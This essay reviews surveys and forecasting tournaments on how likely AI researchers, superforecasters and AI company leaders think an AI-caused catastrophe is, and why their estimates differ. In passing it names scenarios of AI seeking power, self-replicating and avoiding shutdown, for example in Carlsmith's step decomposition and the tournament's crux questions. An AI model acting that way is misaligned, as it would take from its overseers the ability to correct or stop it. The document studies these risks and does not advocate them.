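Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the October 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, about 21,800 people, and found working email addresses for 18,459. They sent each person an advance notice, an invitation and several reminders. In a trial, offering $50 raised the response rate substantially, so they offered it to everybody. The median respondent took about 16 minutes to complete the survey.

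Most questions went to only a random subset of respondents, which kept the survey short and let the organisers test several wordings. Every respondent got the question about the five outcomes, and nearly all got one of three versions of the extinction question.

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence will be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming that somebody builds it | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
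| That future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| That human inability to control future advanced AI systems will cause this | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| That future AI advances will cause this within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |

The mean is two or three times the median in every row except the third, where it is nearly twice the median. It is higher because a minority of very worried respondents gave very high answers. Almost half of the respondents gave 10% or more, which the 5% median alone does not show.

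The mean probability in the third row is three points higher than in the second. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, since people could also use it as a weapon, so the third probability should be no higher than the second. Chance would not easily produce a gap this large in groups of this size. Different people answered the two versions of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves. The most likely explanation is that naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine and therefore seem more probable. Researchers evidently estimated the probability on the spot rather than reporting a settled opinion, and the wording influenced their estimates.

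The first row has the lowest mean, even though it is the only one in which respondents had to assume that somebody builds high-level machine intelligence. This is probably because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes. A researcher who would answer 20% if asked about extinction alone may have little left for it after assigning probabilities to the good, neutral and moderately bad outcomes.

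Wording changes the same researchers' predictions about timing much more than this. They gave machines an even chance of doing every *task* better than humans by 2047, but an even chance of being able to do every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues could not explain the 69-year gap, which had shrunk only to 56 years in the 2024 round. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, lists sensitivity to wording among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. This sensitivity is a good reason to trust the rough size of the 5% but not the exact number.

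Many respondents saw a chance of both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. In the question on five outcomes, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave an extremely good one at least a 5% chance. More than half of those asked about other people's fears thought that concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers thus seem to think that the danger is real but that the public worries for the wrong reasons.

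Two other surveys that Grace and colleagues cite found similar levels of concern. In 2019 a different team asked the question about five outcomes to researchers who had published at two of the same conferences. The 524 who replied, out of 2,652, gave an extremely bad outcome a median probability of 2%. In 2022, 36% of 327 language-processing researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Such a catastrophe would not have to mean extinction, and a respondent could call it plausible while giving it a very low probability.

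### What the UCL survey asked

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, objected to asking researchers for probabilities. They argued that treating researchers as forecasters hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. For their own survey, which ran in June and July 2024, they invited 99,516 people chosen at random from those who had written articles on AI, machine learning, computer vision and language processing in an online repository of scientific papers. The analysis covers 4,260 people in more than 90 countries, over three-quarters of them at universities or research organisations.

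The survey included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Like other open questions, it measures what is on people's minds more than how likely they think it is to happen. The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer.

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
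| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that researchers see AI as a "normal" technology and worry mainly about how people use it. The headline figure represents only about 126 people and depends on how the coders classified the answers. Some answers under "alignment and control" or "disempowerment" describe a loss of human control, which counts as an AI catastrophe if it is permanent. One respondent, for example, feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans". Other answers describe something milder, such as relying on a system nobody has checked. If every answer in the last five rows of the table were about catastrophe, and no answer fell into two of them, the share would be 12%. The true share of researchers who worry most about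 an AI catastrophe is therefore between 3% and 12% of those who answered, not counting anyone who wrote "malicious use" and had an engineered plague in mind.

Karanam makes a similar qualification in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* She did most of the sorting, acknowledges that personal judgment shaped the categories, and notes that more people worried about control or alignment than about existential risk by name. The 3% figure was about the same in universities and industry. Belief in artificial general intelligence made more difference. Among researchers who thought it inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of the others.

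### How 5% and 3% can both be true

Newspapers have used the AI Impacts result to say that researchers fear extinction and the UCL result to say that they don't. The surveys questioned different people in different years, but even the same people could have produced both results, because the surveys asked different questions.

| Researcher | Probability of an AI catastrophe | Greatest worry about AI |
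|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | Hype |
| B | 1% | Biased software |
| C | 1% | False information |
| D | 3% | Lost jobs |
| E | 5% | Criminals using AI |
| F | 5% | Privacy |
| G | 10% | False information |
| H | 20% | Lost jobs |
| I | 30% | Governments spying on their citizens |
| J | 50% | A few companies with too much power |

The two middle answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The mean is 12.5%, and four of the ten gave at least 10%, much as in the AI Impacts survey. Nobody named extinction as their greatest worry. Suppose there were ten such groups, a hundred people in all, and J wrote "human extinction" instead in three of them. The median would still be 5%, and 3% would worry most about extinction.

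J's original answer may look odd, because someone who sees an even chance of catastrophe might be expected to worry about little else. By a strict calculation, even E should, since a 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, more than any plausible amount of false information could cause. Most researchers clearly don't rank their worries this way. They may worry more about harms they can already see, or they may write "5%" when they mean only that they can't rule something out, in which case the number is less reliable than it appears. The two surveys don't show how much each explanation contributes.

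The two teams may disagree mostly about emphasis. In the AI Impacts survey, famous for its 5% figure, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh. The UCL team also found that researchers see misinformation as the more pressing matter.

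### Do the questions presuppose doom?

Several researchers think AI Impacts' survey questions lead respondents toward worrying answers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, said he had read the 2023 questionnaire and declined to fill it in. He said many questions took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some told respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts, and almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen.

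Grace replied that it matters whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she adds that half of the respondents saw questions about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before any mention of extinction. If the questionnaire had annoyed sceptics, many should have quit partway, but 95% of those who answered at least one question finished it.

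Dietterich's point about assumptions applies to only one of the four questions on extinction or similar outcomes, and that one produced the lowest mean. The other three refer to future AI advances and do not assume that high-level machine intelligence will arrive. His more general complaint is harder to dismiss. A researcher who has never considered extinction learns from the question that somebody takes it seriously, and being asked for a percentage encourages people to answer in whole numbers. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning.

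AI Impacts responds that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would write 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give somewhat higher numbers than those who haven't. Both points are reasonable and suggest that a different wording would not drastically lower the median, but only repeating the experiment with AI researchers could show how far it would fall.

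The questions also combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so the answers don't show which outcome respondents feared. Some respondents wrote in the comments that they were thinking of disasters other than extinction. AI Impacts counts this ambiguity among the survey's weaknesses. Headlines saying that researchers see a 5% chance of human *extinction* therefore overstate the finding.

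Critics have also pointed out that AI Impacts has received funds from organisations close to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and gives AI risk a high priority. Grace replies that such funding has been easy to find without pleasing anybody, and that much of it went on the $50 payments, which were meant to reduce bias. The funders' interests may have influenced which questions the group chose to ask, but that is no reason to think they altered the answers.

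### The researchers who did not answer

In 2023, 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted did not take part. If 40% of the 15% who answered gave a probability of at least 10%, the lowest and highest possible shares among everyone contacted are

$$0.15 \times 0.40 = 6\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.15 \times 0.40 + 0.85 = 91\%$$

Arithmetic alone can't rule out any figure between 6% and 91%. It can show what researchers would have had to do to bring each figure about. If the true share is *T*, the two groups must have replied at these rates:

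$$\text{worried} = \frac{0.15 \times 0.40}{T} \qquad \text{others} = \frac{0.15 \times 0.60}{1-T}$$

Here "worried" is short for researchers who would give at least 10%.

| True share giving at least 10% | Reply rate among the worried | Reply rate among the others |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 100% | 10% |
| 12% | 50% | 10% |
| 25% | 24% | 12% |
| 40% | 15% | 15% |
| 60% | 10% | 23% |
| 91% | 7% | 100% |

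The first and last rows are unrealistic because they assume that everyone in a group of busy professionals replied to an email survey. For the true share to be 12%, worried researchers would have had to reply five times as often as the rest. The true share could be 25% if they replied only twice as often, which is plausible.

Several checks make a large imbalance unlikely. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so most people couldn't have decided whether to reply based on their fears. Some could still have guessed that it covered risk, because the invitation linked to earlier surveys and named the organisers, whom a few researchers would have recognised. In 2022 Grace had tried different combinations of logos and affiliations, including MIRI's (Yudkowsky's institute), and found no systematic effect on how many people replied.

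People could also open the survey, dislike it and leave. About 15% of those who opened it left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages before they had to answer, and extinction was mentioned only on the third.

The best check on whether worried researchers skewed the results is AI Impacts' separate analysis of respondents who said they had discussed the social impact of smarter-than-human machines a few times at most. These people are unlikely to have taken part out of fear of extinction, and their median estimate was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Those who had thought about the subject a lot gave a median of 9%. If they were more eager to reply, which Grace thinks probable for safety specialists, the mean and the share giving at least 10% are somewhat too high, but these respondents can't have raised the median much.

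Kestin and Soares adapted a question from the AI Impacts survey for people who had chosen to attend the lecture at Harvard. The audience's mean answer before the talk was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. Self-selection accounts for only part of the gap, because the wording, the date and the population surveyed also differed. Still, if people had answered the AI Impacts survey because they feared extinction, its median should have been well above 5%.

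Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were less likely than average to reply. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored her invitation as she does most such emails, had expected the survey to attract junior people with time to spare.

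These differences matter only if the underrepresented groups hold different opinions. Researchers in industry and academia had the same median of 5%. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance was 58% overall, 59% among the highly cited and 48% among people who had spent twenty years or more in their field. Researchers from Asia, who replied a little less often than average, gave a higher median of 10%. Some of these imbalances push the result up and others push it down, and none is large. Public information doesn't show how worried the non-respondents were, but the median for the whole group was probably close to 5%, and probably between a quarter and a half of the researchers would have given at least 10%.

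The UCL survey had a lower response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people in the analysis are 4.3% of those invited. If 3.4% of them named existential risk, the share among everyone invited could in theory be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%. For that share to be 15%, for example, the researchers most worried about extinction would have had to respond at a rate of 1% and everyone else at 5%. It is hard to see why the people most worried about AI would be a fifth as likely as others to answer a survey about it.

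The UCL team did much less than AI Impacts to test whether its sample was representative. It did not pay respondents or compare them with non-respondents, and it left about 1,000 completed questionnaires out of the analysis. It acknowledges that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly. AI Impacts has criticised the survey on most of these points, though it runs a rival survey and so is not a neutral judge. These weaknesses matter less for the 3% figure than they would for a more even result, because such a rare answer could be common in the field only if researchers who would give it were much less likely to reply. The largest uncertainty is still how the answers were sorted, since sorting the same answers differently could raise the share to 12%.

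## Why experts give such different probabilities

The typical AI researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% or 10%, but well-known experts give figures across the whole scale. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of 0% for LeCun, about 50% for Hinton and Christiano, and almost 100% for Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety.

Estimates differ partly because p(doom) has no agreed definition, and looser definitions produce higher figures. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts put the chance of such an outcome within five years above 10% in 18 of 24 areas of risk. But experts who answer the same precise question can differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

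### What the two sides argue

LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, giving engineers time to find and fix faults. He also expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, so nobody would keep a decisive lead for long. He thinks people will develop countermeasures to AI's dangers, as they always have with new dangers. An AI system built to manipulate people would have to get past each person's own AI assistant, which would be at least as clever and would block it much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He therefore considers rogue superintelligence and AI-made bioweapons manageable.

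Other sceptics argue that nobody has a credible path to building superintelligence soon. Some argue that AI has no reason to want power, because people design it and need not give it the drives to compete and survive that animals evolved. Some doubt that even a hostile AI could kill everyone, because millions of people live in remote places and hunting them down would take great effort for little gain.

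Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that developers would have to write the most complex software ever made without a single bug, then keep it bug-free for a century or more while it rewrote itself. Mathematical checks on software can approach certainty but never reach it, and while companies recover from most computer break-ins, nobody could recover from extinction. Others who worry about catastrophe point to misaligned goals, or expect people to hand over control for efficiency.

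Both arguments have a weak point. A spam filter is useful even if it misses one message in a thousand, but a defence against extinction may have to work every time. Yampolskiy asks for a guarantee, but the lack of one doesn't make disaster nearly certain. Nobody can guarantee that there will be no nuclear war this century either.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) compared LeCun's reasoning with Yampolskiy's. It found that both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

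To see whether this was typical, Koçak and colleagues used AI models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, an interview show. They compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one, found 7,526 contradictory pairs, and traced each contradiction to an underlying disagreement. About 40% of these disagreements were about what causes what, 26% about what will happen, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. One interviewer chose the guests, and what they say in public may not be what convinced them. Still, if the result holds for experts in general, new evidence could in principle settle much of the dispute.

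### How modest disagreements multiply

Small differences in experts' assumptions can make a huge difference to p(doom). The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the risk of catastrophe by 2070 into steps, and Hadshar, who summarised a forecasting tournament on such risks, lists his probabilities. Each is the probability of a step if the previous steps have happened. The last figure in Carlsmith's column is implied by his overall estimate of 5%, and the other two columns are invented.

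| Step | Invented sceptic | Carlsmith | Invented worrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and could seek power, at an affordable cost | 50% | 65% | 95% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 70% | 80% | 95% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely look attractive to use | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Some systems seek power and do enormous damage | 30% | 65% | 90% |
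| The damage becomes a permanent catastrophe | 10% | 37% | 80% |
| All five | 0.1% | 5% | 52% |

The bottom row is the product of the others:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5$$

The sceptic and the worrier differ by at most a factor of eight on any one step, but their final estimates differ by a factor of about 500. They are closest on whether people will build such systems, and furthest apart on whether making them safe is hard and whether the damage would be permanent. LeCun and Yampolskiy also disagree on those last two questions.

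The calculation does not explain why one person gives the same step a probability of 10% and another 80%. Researchers have looked for the cause in experts' social circles, what they have read and how they make forecasts.

### Who joins the safety field

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. These ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The question covered every cause, and one respondent was thinking mainly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. But AI was the main subject, and the median was at least twice as high as in any survey of AI researchers.

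Worried people are more likely to take up safety work in the first place. Suppose that 10% of young researchers put the risk at 25% or more, and that they are twenty times as likely as the others to choose a career in safety. Their share of the safety field would then be

$$\frac{0.10 \times 20}{0.10 \times 20 + 0.90 \times 1} = 69\%$$

The median in the field would be at least 25% even if nobody had changed their mind after joining. The organisers acknowledged this selection effect, and critics added that most guests came from one circle within the safety community.

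Working in the field may also make people more worried. They read the arguments for danger, spend their days with colleagues who accept those arguments, and may leave if they stop believing them. The survey can't separate the two effects because each person answered it only once.

At the Harvard lecture of March 2026, Kestin and Soares found that people new to AI risk arrived about as worried as those who knew the arguments well, as one would expect if worry had drawn them there. After the talk, the newcomers tended to give higher estimates than the others. A first hearing therefore seems to raise estimates, but they found no sign that further exposure does.

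Selection also affects AI researchers outside the safety field. Kestin and Soares suggest that these researchers' estimates could be too low, since somebody convinced that advanced AI would kill everyone is less likely to spend a career building it. Neither the safety leaders' 25% estimate nor the AI researchers' 5% estimate comes from a neutral group.

Expectations about when artificial general intelligence will arrive explain little of the disagreement among the safety leaders. Those who expected it sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timing accounted for about 6% of the variation in their estimates.

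### Knowing the arguments

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether sceptics are unfamiliar with the arguments for AI risk. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading AI conference, and received 111 responses. He asked how well they knew four ideas from safety research and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

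| Idea | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence: the tendency of almost any goal to make self-preservation useful | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition: building AI to do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

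According to Field's abstract, 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but his results show that 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well. Even so, most of them had little knowledge of an idea that is central to the loss-of-control scenario and that Bostrom's book had set out ten years earlier.

Their opinions formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also wanted artificial general intelligence sooner. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The clusters overlap. Among all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic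 risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. If everyone answered both items, at least 20% agreed with both.

Respondents who knew AI safety ideas were less likely to see AI as a tool. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Safety researchers could explain part of this gap, because they know the vocabulary and tend to be worried, and about one in eleven respondents was a safety researcher. About 26 people knew scalable oversight well, and roughly four of them thought people could always turn AI off. If six of the 26 were safety researchers who all disagreed, the share among the remaining 20 would be 20%. That is still about half the figure for the less familiar respondents, but the groups are small, so the gap could partly be luck.

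Familiarity may also be a result of concern, since people who worry about a danger read about it. To test the effect of reading, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts: a passage by Russell on alignment, part of Joy's *Wired* essay, a dramatic forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that mentioned neither extinction nor superhuman AI. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people were still taking part at that stage, about 22 per text, so a small effect would not have shown up. The result suggests that five minutes of reading does not greatly change how worried people are, though years of reading might.

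Some sceptics had read the case and found it weak. One respondent objected that the text relied on naive extrapolation from a graph, and another objected that current language models have no motives of their own. In this survey, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about. Field collected these answers before the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, so fewer people would probably agree today.

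### Four months of argument

If people disagree because they haven't heard each other's reasons, a long discussion should bring their views closer. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various dangers for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over a year or two. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers. They could win money for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

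In the AI questions, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a fall in the population to below 5,000. Hadshar gives the final medians.

| AI causes | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| a catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| a catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| a catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
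| extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were.

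Some participants gave a more practical explanation in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. They described teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, hastily written notes, and replies that took more than a week. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also a selected group, since 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war too, so part of the difference may come from a general tendency to expect disaster.

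Disagreement about when artificial general intelligence will arrive explains only some of the gap between experts and superforecasters. In a survey after the tournament, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2% among experts and 0.225% among superforecasters. When both groups were asked to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, the medians rose to 6% and 1%. The experts' median was then six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

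Both groups nevertheless gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 for preventing existential risks. Someone can think the danger is small and still believe too few people are working on it.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with people chosen because they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls between 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worrier 31. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried experts' fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their estimates did not credit the discussion.

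Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. Both sides also expected powerful AI by 2100. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worriers 88%, that AI would by then outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. But the worriers' median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics also thought that AI would less often develop goals that might lead to extinction, that it would find killing everyone harder, and that society was more likely to respond in time.

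The organisers also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The organisers expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between sceptics and worriers. Sceptics said that demonstrations of harmful behaviour would influence them more than theory, while the worriers' most important questions were about progress in alignment research, so the same news could change one group's estimates and barely affect the other's.

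These differences came from different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of reasoning about the future, which fail if any step is wrong. The worriers started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and they argued that survival also requires many things to go right. Neither starting point is foolish, and no event before 2030 will show which of them applies to AI.

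The two groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worriers 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being in that time. Someone with a p(doom) of 0.12% by 2100 can therefore still see a fair chance of disaster much later. Many sceptics found even their own estimates for this century worryingly high. The project included only 22 people, and staff of its funder, Open Philanthropy, had helped to find the worried ones, so it is better evidence of why people at the extremes disagree than of how common their views are.

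### Which forecasters have been right so far

The outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI progress surprised both groups, and the superforecasters more. On average, the experts gave a 24.6% chance to the progress that AI made on four tests, and the superforecasters gave it 9.7%. The experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI did so in July 2025.

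This counts against sceptics whose main reason was that AI would advance slowly. It is much weaker evidence about whether advanced AI would be dangerous. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the more accurate people were no more or less worried about the long term than the less accurate.

By 2026 experts and superforecasters largely agreed about the pace of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, if it arrives this century. The institute now runs a regular panel, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues set up with 339 experts (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

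The next survey asked panel members to assume either slow progress up to 2030, with AI remaining a capable assistant, or rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Beliefs about speed can therefore account for roughly a fivefold difference between experts. The final medians of the 11 sceptics and the 11 worriers differed by a factor of about 170, so most of that gap must come from something else.

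### Developers and technology workers

YouGov's survey of early 2026 found that people who had ever worked in the technology industry, in any job from engineer to receptionist, were about as concerned as other Americans that a technology will end the human race. But more of them thought it likely that a technology would eventually become more intelligent than people (54%, compared with 46% of all adults). Another 20%, about the same share as among the public, thought this had already happened.

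Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys far more developers every year. Its recent questions on AI have mostly covered which tools developers use, whether they trust the output and whether they fear for their jobs. The answers can't show what developers think about extinction. A programmer who distrusts an AI tool because it writes faulty code may, for the same reason, doubt that it could ever take over the world.

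Experts' views differ much more by whether they work on safety than by whether they work in industry. Field's respondents rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Industry staff averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. The industry and safety groups were small, but the gap between safety researchers and everyone else is too wide to be explained by rounding or wording. On the institute's panel, forecasts of AI progress by computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists differed significantly in only 32 of 408 comparisons in 2025. Chance alone would produce about 20.

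### Why experts are less uneasy than the public

Experts are much more positive than the public about AI in general. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts during 2024. eWeek reported that 15% of the experts and 51% of the public were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 47% of the experts and 11% of the public were more excited than concerned. Asked about the next twenty years, 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States.

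An expert can give these answers and still have a substantial p(doom). Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that AI brings great benefits, a 15% chance that it changes little and a 5% chance that it ends humanity. She can honestly say that she is more excited than concerned and expects a positive effect, although her p(doom) equals the median in most surveys of AI researchers. Pew's question is about daily life, so a small chance of an enormous loss hardly affects the answer.

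The size of the gap also depends on which members of the public answer. In the institute's spring 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts expected a positive effect over twenty years, almost the same share as in Pew's survey, but 42% of the public did too. Most of the panel's public members had actively participated in earlier studies, and even after weighting they may be more interested in technology than the average American.

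The public is more uneasy than experts about living with AI, but it was less pessimistic about large disasters. In the panel's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%.

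## What leaders and staff of AI companies say

AI Impacts believes its surveys miss many researchers at frontier companies, and no pollster seems to have surveyed a random sample of those companies' employees. The evidence on what their leaders and staff think comes from open letters, interviews, resignations and remarks to journalists, all from people who chose to speak.

### Two texts from 2023

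In March 2023, a letter from the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Musk, Bengio and Russell signed it, as did Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, and a few researchers at DeepMind. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter was vague about what needed pausing. Musk had set up his own AI company, xAI, also in March, which gave critics a reason to doubt his motives.

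Two months later Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence about the risk of extinction from AI, published by the Center for AI Safety. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief technology officer, also signed, as did Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, did not sign.

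A chief executive who signed the pause letter would have promised to stop his company's main work while rivals might carry on. The Statement on AI Risk only called for making the risk a global priority, so it committed its signatories to nothing. By signing it, the leaders of three frontier companies said publicly that AI might cause extinction, but not how likely they thought this was or what they would give up to prevent it.

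### Numbers from company leaders

Some leaders had voiced the fear years earlier. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave an interviewer a rough probability of human extinction from AI. In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects statements about catastrophe from AI experts. It shows that some very worried people hold senior posts, but not how common they are, because Yudkowsky and Soares picked people who see a high risk. *СМИ* (2025), an article on the Russian news site Holod, lists the figures that Axios gathered from chief executives in June 2025.

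| Who | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, DeepMind | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Jan Leike, then at OpenAI | 2023 | More than 10% and less than 90% |
| Victoria Krakovna, Google DeepMind | 2023 | About 20% that she will die from AI before 2100 |
| Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI | 2024 | 50%, with no deadline |
| Elon Musk, xAI | by June 2025 | 20% that AI destroys humanity |
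| Sundar Pichai, Google | by June 2025 | Fairly high, with no number |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | 25% that things go "really, really badly" |

Most of these figures are higher than the 5% or 10% that the typical AI researcher gives, but they refer to different outcomes. Amodei's phrase could include disasters that humanity would survive, and Krakovna was estimating the chance of her own death. In 2023 Paul Christiano gave separate figures for two outcomes within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete. He put the chance that most people die at 20% and the chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future at 46%.

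### From warnings to calls for a slowdown

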